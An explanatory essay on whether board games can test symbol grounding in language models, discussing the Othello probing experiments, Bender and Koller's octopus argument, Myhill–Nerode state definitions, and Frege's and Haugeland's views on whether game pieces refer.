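# Can board games test whether language models ground their symbols?

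## Board games, move records and the question of grounding

The symbol grounding problem, studied in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, is to explain what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for, called its referent. A person reading the word "horse" supplies the connection to horses without noticing. In the strict sense, grounding is whatever connects a symbol, or a state inside a machine, to its referent without an outside interpreter supplying the connection. The problem grew out of debates over the artificial intelligence of the 1980s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, revived it because they learn mostly from text.

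Researchers have used board games as a test case by training small language models only on written records of Othello or chess games. They found that the models came to encode where the pieces stood. Some people take this as evidence that a machine can learn meaning from text alone. Others reply that an Othello position is not the sort of thing a word like "horse" stands for, and that recovering a position from move records shows nothing about reference.

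### Othello and its move records

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Players name the squares by column, a to h from left to right, and by row, 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on d5 and e4 and white on d4 and e5, and Black moves first.

In Othello, a player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require the player to turn over all the trapped discs, even when leaving some alone would be better play. Only lines that end in the new disc count, so a disc that ends up between two enemy discs because of other flips stays as it is. A player must move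 if they can trap a disc, and otherwise passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs of their colour on the board wins.

*Othello* (Rose, 2005), a handbook by a former world champion, illustrates the rules with a game that Black opens on f5. This move traps the white disc on e5 between black discs on f5 and d5 and turns it black. White answers on f6, which traps the same disc diagonally between f6 and d4 and turns it white again.

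A move record is the written list of moves, and for this game it so far reads "f5, f6". The disc on e5 has changed colour twice, but e5 will never appear in the list, because players only write down the squares where they place new discs and the four central squares are full from the start. As Rose points out, a transcript gives the order of the moves but not which discs flipped, so a reader who wants the position has to replay the game. A bare list of squares also leaves out passes, so it doesn't mark where White had to pass and Black moved twice in a row.

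### Next-token prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how it learns. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable in that context and the others less so. Repeated over billions of words, these small adjustments enable the model to produce fluent text, although the training procedure supplies only tokens.

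The same scheme works on Othello if each square's name is a token and each game a sentence. After Black opens with f5, for instance, White can legally reply with d6, f4 or f6. A model that has learned well from records of randomly chosen legal moves will divide nearly all its probability among those three.

### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990) gave the classic statement of the grounding problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He criticized the theory that the mind is a symbol system, meaning a set of tokens combined by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the system's strings as statements about the world, but then the meaning comes from the people, as it does with a printed book. A theory of the mind cannot explain meaning by relying on another mind to interpret the symbols.

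Harnad's illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one string of unfamiliar characters and find only more of them, in what he called a merry-go-round. This would be very hard but not impossible. Codebreakers have managed something like it with ancient scripts, because they already had a language and knew a good deal about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary alone, and he added in a 1990 footnote that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help either. Such a body of text is much like a language model's training data.

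Harnad proposed tying some symbols to the senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes from its sensory input has grounded the words "horse" and "stripes". It can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and the new word is grounded through the old ones. His test for grounding was partly behavioural, in that the system had to be able to tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

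He aimed the argument at rule-based programs and saw neural networks as part of the solution, since a network could learn to sort sensory input into categories. Language models are also neural networks, but their input is text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for them, with vectors in place of symbols. They separate this problem from the question of whether machines understand anything, because an internal state might be about horses even in a system that understands nothing.

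### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding). They call any observable realisation of language its form: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning they define as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

that is, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to get across. With "Open the window!" the intent concerns a window in a room that speaker and listener share. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, the part that stays constant from one use to the next, and this too connects language to something that is not language.

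Given these definitions, the argument is that a model trained only on form receives the e's but never an i or an s, so its data contain no information about which e goes with which i. More data of the same kind would not help, just as adding rows to the left-hand column of a two-column table does not fill in the right-hand one.

Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, which is extremely good at statistical patterns, taps the cable and listens until it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. O has encountered coconuts and rope only as words, so it imitates the kind of thing B used to say and praises the idea. A accepts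 this, but only because she reads sense into it. Finally a bear attacks, and A, holding some sticks, begs for advice on making a weapon, but O can't give her any.

In a companion example closer to board games, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a large public store of software, but never given a program's inputs or outputs. They say it would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, and that this is their point, because what a program does is not in its text. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller granted that a learner could get at the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding in addition to form.

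The octopus story contains a claim about what a learner can acquire and a forecast of how it will perform, and one could be true without the other. Bender and Koller expected O's replies to expose it eventually, since people keep saying new things and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of prompt and response. When they put the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the reply was useless. Today's chatbots deal with such requests easily. This is evidence against the forecast, but imperfect evidence, because their makers train them on human judgements and often on images as well as on raw text. The claim about acquiring meaning could still be true, because a system could give sound advice about coconuts while none of its states referred to coconuts. Harnad saw little new in the argument, and wrote in a blog post, *ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding*, that Bender's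 distinction between form and meaning is really the symbol grounding problem.

### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, cited Bender and Koller among those who think training on sequences is inherently limiting, and looked for evidence in a controlled setting. They trained a small GPT-style network on Othello move records alone, and it learned to continue games with moves that were nearly always legal. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a chosen fact from a network's internal activations, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white, and the probes did so with high accuracy. When the team edited the activations so that a probe's output matched a different position, the network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal there. The network had received only form, yet it encoded the situation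 the tokens came from, which had seemed to be missing. Many readers took this as a counterexample to the octopus argument. Andrew Ng, in his letter *Does AI Understand the World*, called it "a compelling demonstration" that language models build world models, internal representations of the process behind their input. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, described the Othello studies as perhaps the most widely cited evidence of this kind.

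Kenneth Li retold the experiment as a parable in his Gradient article *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* Two friends play Othello by an open window, calling out their moves, and a crow outside hears them but cannot see the board. After many games, the crow starts to call out legal moves. The friends find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in the current board position. When one of them secretly rearranges it, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concluded that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, but declined to say whether it understands what it hears.

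The crow thought experiment answers the octopus one, but the two animals face different tasks. The octopus needed to know what a coconut is, and it had only the messages on the cable. The crow can get everything it needs from the moves. Together with the rules, they determine a single board at each step, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes, and Li and colleagues themselves say that a program to compute it is easy to write. The objection is that the position summarizes the move record, and that a disc on e5 does not stand for anything outside the game. Bender and Koller had already allowed that a learner might extract a kind of "deep syntax" from form alone, but they denied that this would be meaning.

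Part of the trouble is the word "external". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the network with an internal representation of "the external state of the board". The board is external to the network, but it is less clear that it is external to the game. In the parable, a wooden board sits on the table, but most of the records in the experiment came from a program that chose legal moves at random, with no players and no wooden board.

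Bender and Koller's own definition weakens the objection, though. They say that communicative intents can concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems, so it is not obvious why text could not be about an Othello position.

### Three questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one.

Experiments that probe and edit the network's activations can show whether it encodes the board position, without any theory of meaning. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes this approach to the Othello network and leaves aside the debate over whether language models learn meaning.

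Better probes will not settle whether the encoding is about anything. The image in a camera closely matches the scene in front of it but, as Harnad observed, means the scene only to someone who interprets it. So a theory has to specify what is needed beyond a match. In a later summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière name two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system. They tentatively suggest that a network trained only to predict legal moves may meet both conditions.

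Even if the Othello encoding is about the board, the result might not carry over to ordinary language. An Othello position contains everything in the earlier moves that affects which moves are legal next, and the researchers knew the position and the rules before they began. Li wrote in The Gradient that for a real language model, people know at best a small fraction of the world model behind the text. Speakers also make mistakes and lie, so a sentence about a coconut does not establish the facts about the coconut. But even if the Othello encoding is about nothing, some state of a chatbot could still be about coconuts, because most ordinary text is written by people who live in the world and contains traces of what they saw and did, which a list of random legal moves does not.

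Whether board games can test grounding depends heavily on what a game position is, and there are three main views. The first is that pieces and positions refer to nothing, so even a perfect encoding of them is no evidence about reference. The second is that a game is a small world of its own, whose positions are real, though abstract, things that a network's states can be about. The third is that a piece's meaning is its functional role, the part it plays under the rules, so a network that has mastered the rules needs no outside referent.

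## In what sense the moves fix the position

Whatever a game position is, a move record determines it. All three views accept this. The objection to the Othello result goes further, though, and holds that the position is nothing beyond the moves. That could mean any of these:

- Anyone who knows the rules can compute the state from the moves.
- The state is the same thing as the sequence of moves.
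- The set of legal records is enough to define the state, without any mention of a board.

Only the claim about computing is true as it stands.

### Computing the state from the moves

The position in Othello, meaning the arrangement of discs, does not settle what may happen next, because it also matters whose turn it is. The state is therefore the board plus the player to move. Write s₀ for the state at the start, m_t for move number t, and s_t for the state after that move. The rules of the game then amount to an update rule δ, which takes a state and a move and gives the next state:

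s_t = δ(s_{t−1}, m_t)

Anyone who starts from s₀ and applies δ once per move will reach s_t, however long the record is. In Othello, δ puts a disc on the named square, flips the trapped discs and gives the turn to the opponent. If the opponent has no legal move, the turn goes back to the same player, so δ recovers the passes that a list of squares leaves out.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) splits the rules more finely. It defines a game as a triple (B₀, V, U), where B₀ is the starting board, V is a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and U is an update rule that gives the board after a move. Two games can then share V and differ in U.

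The first few moves show how δ works. The diagrams below include only columns b to f and rows 2 to 6, as the rest of the board is empty. X is a black disc, O is a white disc and a star marks a legal move.

```
Start, Black to move      After d3, White to move

    b c d e f                 b c d e f
 2  . . . . .              2  . . . . .
 3  . . * . .              3  . * X * .
 4  . * O X .              4  . . X X .
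 5  . . X O *              5  . * X O .
 6  . . . * .              6  . . . . .
```

Black's disc on d3 traps the white disc on d4 against d5 and turns it black. White now has a single disc, on e5, so any white move has to trap a black disc against it. Three moves do this: c3 traps d4 along the diagonal, e3 traps e4 along the column, and c5 traps d5 along the row. Each leaves Black with different choices.

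```
After d3 c3          After d3 e3          After d3 c5

    b c d e f            b c d e f            b c d e f
 2  . . . . .         2  . . . . *         2  . . . . .
 3  * O X . .         3  . . X O *         3  . . X . .
 4  . * O X .         4  . . X O *         4  . . X X .
 5  . . X O *         5  . . X O *         5  . O O O .
 6  . . . * .         6  . . . . *         6  * * * * *
```

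Black may play b3, c4, e6 or f5 after c3, any square from f2 to f6 after e3, and any square from b6 to f6 after c5. That makes 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 three-move records beginning with d3. Black's four possible first moves are mirror images or rotations of one another, so there are 4 × 14 = 56 three-move records in all. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the same count in its entry *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply* (Reversi is an older name for the game, and a ply is one move by one player).

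Information theory has a compact way of saying that the record leaves nothing open. The conditional entropy H(S | M) measures, in bits, how uncertain S remains on average for someone who knows M:

H(S | M) = −Σ_m p(m) Σ_s p(s | m) log₂ p(s | m)

Here M is the record and S is the state. Given any legal record, one state has probability 1 and all others have probability 0, so every term in the sum is zero and H(S | M) = 0. This holds however well the players play. In a card game, an unrevealed hand would usually keep the entropy above zero.

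The position can be hard to work out even though its entropy given the moves is zero. Most people who read a list of forty chess moves won't know where the pieces end up. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) built a benchmark around this difficulty. They define the chess state as a function of the moves, as above, and ask a network to output it after every move as 75 labels. Of these, 64 describe the board, one per square. The other 11 cover whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available, whether a pawn can capture *en passant*, and two move counters.

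### Different records, one position

Two different records can lead to the same state, so the state is distinct from the record. This happens often in chess. In chess notation N stands for a knight, so 1.Nf3 Nf6 means that White moves a knight to f3 and Black moves one to f6. The openings 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Nc3 Nc6 and 1.Nc3 Nc6 2.Nf3 Nf6 bring out the same four knights in a different order. Both end with the same pieces on the same squares and White to move.

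In Othello too, different move records can lead to the same position, from the third move on. *Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply* (Brobecker, 2006) gives 54 positions after three moves, while there are 56 records. Its companion sequence, *Number of Othello positions with unique realization* (Brobecker, 2006), shows that 52 of these positions have only one record each, so the other two must share the remaining four records.

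One pair is d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3. Black's first move, whether d3 or c4, turns the disc on d4 black, White's c3 turns it white, and the third move turns it black again. Both records end with black discs on c4, d3, d4, d5 and e4 and white discs on c3 and e5. The other pair, f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6 f5, is the first pair rotated by half a turn.

The number of records that lead to the same position grows quickly. After thirteen moves there are about 18.4 billion records but only 3.8 billion positions, an average of nearly five per position, and fewer than a third of the positions have only one record. This overlap starts sooner in chess, where OEIS's *Chess* lists 8,902 games but only 5,362 positions after three single moves.

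The record always determines the position, but some positions can be reached by more than one record. In Othello games of three random legal moves, each of the four overlapping records has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/48, so together they make up a twelfth of all games. In those games the position is compatible with two equally likely records, which is one bit of uncertainty. In all other games the position determines the record. Hence H(M | S) = 1/12 of a bit, while H(S | M) = 0.

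This matters for the objection to the Othello result because a copy of the moves would distinguish d3 c3 c4 from c4 c3 d3, while a description of the position must treat them alike. A network that encodes the position has therefore reorganised its input. A critic could accept this and still say that the position is just a convenient way of grouping move records, and that no board is needed.

### Defining the state without a board

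Suppose someone has never seen an Othello board and doesn't know that the game has discs or colours, but has the complete set L of legal game records, finished and unfinished. In the 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode found how to derive states from such a set.

Their idea is to call two histories equivalent when exactly the same continuations are legal after both. In symbols, with h₁x meaning the history h₁ followed by the moves x:

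h₁ ~ h₂ if and only if, for every sequence x, h₁x ∈ L exactly when h₂x ∈ L

Histories that are equivalent to each other form a class, and each class serves as a state. Write [h] for the class that contains h. The start state is the class of the empty record, and the update rule is

δ([h], m) = [hm]

It doesn't matter which history from the class one uses. If h₁ and h₂ allow the same continuations, then so do h₁m and h₂m for any legal move m, because a sequence s can follow h₁m exactly when m followed by s can follow h₁, and the same is true of h₂. So the legal records determine both the states and the rule for moving between them.

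The Myhill–Nerode theorem connects these classes to finite automata, which are abstract machines that have finitely many states and move between them according to the symbols they read. A finite automaton can recognise a set of sequences if and only if the set has finitely many classes, and the smallest automaton that does so has exactly one state for each class. Othello meets this condition because a game has at most 60 moves, so L is finite. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theorem and builds tests of trained networks from the same idea.

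The records d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3 are equivalent because they lead to the same board with the same player to move. The one-move records d3 and c4 lead to different boards, but White may play c3, e3 or c5 after either. The difference affects which moves are legal only a move later. If White answers d3 with c3, Black can play b3, which traps the white disc on c3 against the black one on d3. If White answers c4 with c3, Black can't play b3 because d3 is empty.

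A definition based only on legal next moves would therefore put d3 and c4 in the same state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this grouping a "next-token coarsening" of the states in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Myhill and Nerode's definition avoids it because it covers continuations of every length.

Some differences between positions only show up several moves later. The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues uses a simplified game, cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. In one of its examples, two grids have the same legal next moves, and the shortest continuation that is legal on one but not the other is four moves long.

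The state in this game is the number of discs in each column. It leaves out who dropped which disc. Anyone with the record could work that out, since the players take turns, but it doesn't affect which columns are still open. So a fact can be computable from the moves but missing from the state that the legal records define.

### Finished games

Othello has the same gap, and it is widest at the end of the game. When all 64 squares are full, neither player can move, so the only legal continuation is to add nothing, whether Black has won 40–24 or White has won 33–31. The same is true of games that end early because neither player can trap a disc, so every finished game is in the same state by Myhill and Nerode's definition.

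The colours on the final board, which decide the winner, are therefore not part of that state. They are still a function of the moves, because replaying the game with δ gives the final board, and counting its discs gives the winner. But δ here is the full rule for placing and turning discs, and the set of legal records does not contain that rule.

The legal continuations start to provide less information about colour before the last move. If a single empty square remains, say a1, and the next player can legally fill it, the only continuations are to stop there or to play a1, whether the board is nearly all black or nearly all white. In the opening, colours strongly affect what can follow, as the example of b3 shows, so the legal continuations provide much more information about them.

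For Othello, one can list four descriptions of a game in progress, each of which keeps less than the one above it.

| Description | Different records that it treats alike |
|---|---|
| The record itself | None |
| The board and the player to move | d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3 |
| All legal continuations | Any two finished games |
| Legal next moves only | d3 and c4 |

If each finished record ended with the score, a 40–24 win would no longer be equivalent to a 33–31 loss, but two full boards with the same score and the colours in different places would still be equivalent. To save the claim by changing the records, one would have to include every colour, and the records would then no longer be just lists of moves.

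### Repeated positions in chess

In chess, a diagram of the pieces can omit information that affects which continuations are legal. After 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8, every piece is back on its starting square, it is White's turn again, and both players still have the right to castle because no king or rook has moved.

Article 9 of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, covers draws and counts this as the same position, so the position has now appeared twice. A player may claim a draw if it appears a third time, but play continues if neither does. The game ends automatically in a draw if it appears a fifth time.

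This means the two histories are not equivalent. Suppose the players now bring the knights out and back three times, and White then wants to play the pawn move e4. From a fresh start, the opening position would have appeared four times, and e4 would be legal. After 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8, it would have appeared five times, and the game would already be over. The game also ends once each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a full state must include a count of those moves.

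*En passant* captures are a simpler case. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. The openings 1.e4 a6 2.e5 d5 and 1.e4 d5 2.e5 a6 lead to the same diagram, but White can capture *en passant* only in the first, where Black has just played d5. OEIS lists 72,078 positions after four single moves but only 71,852 diagrams, which omit castling and *en passant* information.

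The earlier example of the two knight openings needs a small correction. Both games reach the same position, but only the one that starts 1.Nf3 Nf6 has already passed through the position with just those two knights out. If the players later retreat the other pair of knights, the repetition counts will differ. A pawn move such as 3.e4 removes the difference, because pawns can't move backwards and so no earlier position can recur. From then on the two records share a state in the strictest sense.

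The state can still be computed from the moves, because the record also shows repetitions and move counts. But someone has to decide what goes into the state. Walker and Lyons include the move counters but leave out the history of earlier positions, so their 75 labels don't fully determine what may happen next under FIDE's laws.

### What the rules contribute

The equation H(S | M) = 0 assumes a fixed and known δ. Chawla and colleagues show how much depends on this with a variant of Othello called NoMidFlip. It has the same starting board and the same test for legal moves as the ordinary game. The difference is that a player turns over only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. With one or two trapped discs this changes nothing, but with three, the middle one keeps its colour. In the row below, White plays on the starred square:

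```
Before          O X X X *
Othello         O O O O O
NoMidFlip       O O X O O
```

A list of moves fixes the position only together with the rules. Here the list is the same in both games, but the boards differ, and the legal moves may soon differ too. Chawla and colleagues note that many sequences are legal in both games yet lead to different boards. If such a list were equally likely to come from either game, a reader who didn't know which game was played would need one more bit of information to know the board.

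The Othello network faced a harder problem than choosing between two known games, because Li and colleagues gave it no prior knowledge of the rules or the board's structure. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* lists two things a person uses to get from tokens to a board, a convention that matches each token to a square and the update rule. Replaying a game is routine for a person who knows these. The network received neither, so it had to infer whatever it needed from the records and find a way of tracking play that made sense of millions of games.

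The game records limit what a model can learn about the rules. A sample of games in which nobody ever trapped three discs in a line would fit Othello and NoMidFlip equally well. More games would eventually distinguish the two, but even the complete set of legal records leaves some rules open. If the disc that fills the board's last empty square turned nothing over, the legal records would be exactly those of ordinary Othello, but the final boards, and sometimes the winners, would be different.

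Vafa and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model which correctly predicts the set of legal next moves after every legal sequence has recovered the whole set of legal sequences. Even this perfect model's training data would not show whether the last move of a game turns discs over. If the model's activations encoded the correct final colours, it would have computed them by applying a rule learned from earlier moves to the last one.

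## The view that game pieces refer to nothing

If a black disc doesn't stand for anything, a network could compute the right colour for every disc on a full board and still refer to nothing. People who think game pieces don't refer can accept all the Othello results, because they think the experiments measured something other than reference. Their view is much older than neural networks, and its classic statement comes from a dispute about arithmetic.

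### The black king and Sirius

Johannes Thomae and Gottlob Frege were both mathematicians at the University of Jena. In an 1898 textbook, Thomae called arithmetic "a game with signs which one may well call empty". He meant that within the game a sign has no content except what the rules of calculation give it. He compared this to chess, in which players give the pieces properties that determine how they behave. He thought arithmetic could leave aside the question of what numbers are.

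Frege answered in 1903, in the second volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic). He found pieces in chess and rules for handling them, but no content. In his view, the rules do not make the black king designate something in the way the name "Sirius" designates a star. He thought it proper to say only that "the rules of chess treat of the black king". He also denied that a rule is the meaning of a piece, since one rule often covers several pieces and several rules cover the same piece.

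A chess player who moves the king isn't using it to refer to something else, whereas an astronomer who writes "Sirius" is interested in the star and could have used another name for it.

Frege thought that number signs do refer, and that this is why people can apply arithmetic. A physicist can use an equation because it expresses a thought, which may be true or false, whereas a chess position expresses no thought that anyone could apply. He added that people could apply chess too if positions expressed thoughts and every legal move led from one thought to another. He was therefore claiming only that the rules of chess don't give a position a meaning, not that it could never have one.

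He also imagined a pupil who is given the formulas of Frege's own logical system as if they were starting positions in chess, along with the rules for transforming them. The pupil doesn't know what any of the signs mean, but has to reach a certain theorem. Frege granted that the pupil might succeed, and might even find the same proof Frege had found. Since he believed that these signs had a reference, the example shows that someone can handle signs correctly without learning what they refer to. The Othello network is in a similar position, except that its signs may not refer to anything.

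### Playing a game and describing it

Frege distinguished a game from the theory of the game. Chess contains only moves, but there can be theorems about chess, such as that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king. This theorem is true and refers to pieces, while the pieces themselves are neither true nor false. Frege warned that using the same marks both as pieces in a game and as signs in its theory causes great confusion.

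Move records are hard to classify under this distinction. The "f5" on an Othello score sheet names a square, and the sheet as a whole records what two people did. Unlike a disc, this record can be false, as when the scorekeeper writes "f4" by mistake. By Frege's own standard, the tokens in a move record seem closer to "Sirius" than to the black king.

A defender of the view can reply that the squares belong to the game, so their names don't refer to anything outside it. They can also point out that most of the records in Li and colleagues' experiment came from a program, which made each move just by writing down a square, as people do in chess by post, so the names in those records take the place of pieces.

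### What Thomae meant by a sign

Lawrence (2023), in *Frege, Thomae, and Formalism*, argues that Frege misread his colleague. Frege took signs to be marks on paper or a blackboard, but the signs that mattered most to Thomae were infinite decimals, which nobody can write out. The decimal 3.1415… was his sign for the sequence

3; 3.1; 3.14; 3.141; 3.1415; …

Thomae defined addition of two such sequences term by term, and defined the other operations similarly. Once he had shown that the sequences obey the usual laws of arithmetic, he could treat them as numbers and ignore their internal structure.

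On this reading, Thomae used the comparison with chess to illustrate a change in point of view. A player stops thinking of a piece as brown wood and starts thinking of it as a bishop, and a mathematician can likewise stop thinking of a sequence as an endless list and start thinking of it as something to add and multiply. Thomae was not trying to show that rules can give meaning to meaningless marks. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011) accepts Lawrence's account, calls the position Frege attacked a straw man, and admits that earlier editions followed Frege's version.

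This may succeed as a defence of Thomae, but Frege could still be right about the black king. Lawrence tentatively suggests that rules can set up a relation he calls encoding, which is different from designation, and he does not claim that they make a piece designate something. The decimal 3.1415… encodes the sequence above because a simple procedure turns one into the other, but the letter π does not encode it, since nobody could get the sequence from the letter without having learned what it stands for.

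According to Lawrence, chess pieces encode nothing in this sense. But a record of moves encodes a position, because replaying the moves is a procedure for recovering that position. Using a probe to read the position from a network's activations is also such a procedure. So the Othello network could encode positions in Lawrence's sense without designating anything in Frege's. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought Frege had overlooked another possibility, that signs can have a use without standing for anything.

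### Formal systems

*Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) describes chess, arithmetic and computer programs as formal systems, which are games played by manipulating tokens according to rules. The tokens, the starting position and the moves allowed in each position fully define such a system.

Formal systems in Haugeland's sense have three properties. They are self-contained, which means that only their own tokens, positions and moves affect them. A fire in the building does not change which chess moves are legal, and neither does the weight or price of a piece. They are also perfectly definite, so, barring mistakes, no move is a borderline case. Finally, they are finitely checkable. In Othello, for example, a player can tell whether a move is legal by looking at no more than 26 squares, the one they want to play on and up to 25 others in line with it.

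Haugeland contrasts such games with politics and courtship, where almost anything could turn out to matter. In a formal system, even a token's type depends only on how the rules treat it. Some fancy chess sets use a different figurine for every pawn, but the figurines are all pawns because they move like pawns.

Haugeland concluded that, considered only as formal systems, "games, logic, and mathematics are all equally meaningless". He allowed that tokens can also have an interpretation, a systematic assignment of meanings that relates them to the outside world, but he held that this is an addition and has no effect on which moves are legal. His view is therefore closer than it sounds to that of Frege, who thought arithmetic was meaningful and chess was not.

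As a result, two systems can look very different and be essentially the same. Haugeland calls them formally equivalent if they meet three conditions:

1. Each position in one system has a unique corresponding position in the other.
2. The two starting positions correspond.
3. Whenever a player can get from one position to another in one system, a player can get from the corresponding position to the corresponding position in the other.

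His example is peg solitaire. The board is a cross with 33 holes, and every hole but the central one starts with a peg in it. The player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole, removes the peg in between, and tries to finish with a single peg in the centre.

The other game uses 33 dominoes and two baskets, called start and finish. Each domino has a letter and a numeral, and all except D4 begin in the start basket. On each move, the player picks three dominoes with the same letter and consecutive numerals, or the same numeral and consecutive letters, and switches each to the opposite basket. The move is legal only if the start basket holds the middle domino and exactly one of the outer two. The aim is to end with only D4 in the start basket.

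The dominoes form the cross when arranged in order of letter and numeral. A domino in the start basket corresponds to a peg in its hole, so switching D2, D3 and D4 is the same as jumping the peg at D2 over D3 into D4. But someone could play with the baskets for years without suspecting that there was a board.

### Three numbers that add up to 15

Readers can check the equivalence by hand with a smaller example. Two players take turns picking an unclaimed number from 1 to 9. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.

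This is noughts and crosses on the following board:

```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

Every row, column and diagonal of this magic square adds up to 15, which makes eight winning lines. There are also exactly eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9:

9+5+1, 9+4+2, 8+6+1, 8+5+2, 8+4+3, 7+6+2, 7+5+3, 6+5+4

So three numbers add up to 15 if and only if they lie in a line. Claiming a number corresponds to marking its square, and both games begin with all numbers or squares free. The games therefore meet all of Haugeland's conditions, and their winning positions also correspond.

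Take the record 5, 1, 2, 8, 6, 4, 7, with X moving first and O second:

| Move | Claiming numbers | Noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
| X: 5 | X holds 5. | X takes the centre. |
| O: 1 | O holds 1. | O takes the middle of the right column. |
| X: 2 | X now needs 8, since 5+2+8 = 15. | X takes the top left corner and needs the bottom right. |
| O: 8 | O claims it and now needs 6, since 1+8+6 = 15. | O blocks the diagonal and needs the top right corner. |
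| X: 6 | X claims it, and can win with 4 (5+6+4) or 7 (2+6+7). | X blocks the column, and threatens the other diagonal and the top row. |
| O: 4 | O claims 4 and now needs 3, since 8+4+3 = 15. | O blocks the diagonal and needs the middle of the bottom row. |
| X: 7 | X wins with 2+6+7 = 15. | X wins with the top row. |

The final board is

```
X X X
. X O
O . O
```

A commentator on the number game would talk about totals and one on noughts and crosses would talk about corners, but both would write down the same seven digits. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible complete games, and with the squares numbered in this way, the list of their records is also the complete list for the number game. Since the two games have the same legal records, they also have the same states under Myhill and Nerode's definition.

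### Lines or sums?

Suppose someone trains a small network on this list, starting from random settings. Nothing in the training data determines whether the network represents lines or sums, because the same file describes both games. A probe that reads which player holds each number also reads which player has marked each square, and only the researchers' labels for its output differ.

Researchers could look for the method the network uses to recognize a winning triple. The network might give each token a size and check whether three sizes add up to a certain total. It might give each token a place on a grid and check whether three places lie in a line. Or it might just store the eight winning triples. Interventions could help distinguish these methods.

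But this would not reveal which game the records came from. A network might learn to add from the records of people who only ever drew noughts and crosses, if adding were the easier way to predict the next token. The digits would not reveal it either, because "5" is an arbitrary token to a network that starts from random settings, and training would go just as well with the names of nine fruits.

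Even someone who knows that the records describe a grid can't tell from them where everything is. The magic square can be rotated or reflected to give eight versions, all with the same numbers in line with each other. Similarly, reflecting an Othello board in the diagonal from a1 to h8 swaps f5 and e6, leaves the starting position unchanged, and turns every legal game into another legal game. So a model trained only on the records can't find out which of these two squares people call f5.

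### When one interpretation stands out

Haugeland had a test that might seem to help. He agreed that tokens in themselves do not favour any interpretation, but argued that one interpretation can still stand out from the rest. His example is a machine that prints strings of ordinary arithmetic symbols in what looks like a meaningless order, such as

84-1×5=

Perhaps the symbols are in code. Under one code, this string reads 2×6 = 7÷9, and all the machine's outputs are false. Under another, it reads 8−4 = 3+1, and they are all true. The fifteen symbols can be reassigned among themselves in over a trillion ways, most of which produce gibberish.

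Haugeland thought the successful code reflected a genuine connection between the symbols and numbers, because it supports inferences in both directions. If the machine begins a string with "7401", the code translates this as "9 − 6 =", so the next symbol should be the one for three. Someone who knew only the symbols' shapes would have trouble guessing that symbol.

In the game of 15, however, both interpretations make sense of every win and support the same predictions. After the moves 5, 1 and 2, a person who thinks about sums and a person who thinks about lines both expect O to claim 8.

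In Haugeland's own example, one code clearly fits best, partly because he only compared codes that assign the symbols to the usual numbers and operations. If he had allowed codes that assign them to other things with the same structure, some would have fit just as well. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in a general form in 1928.

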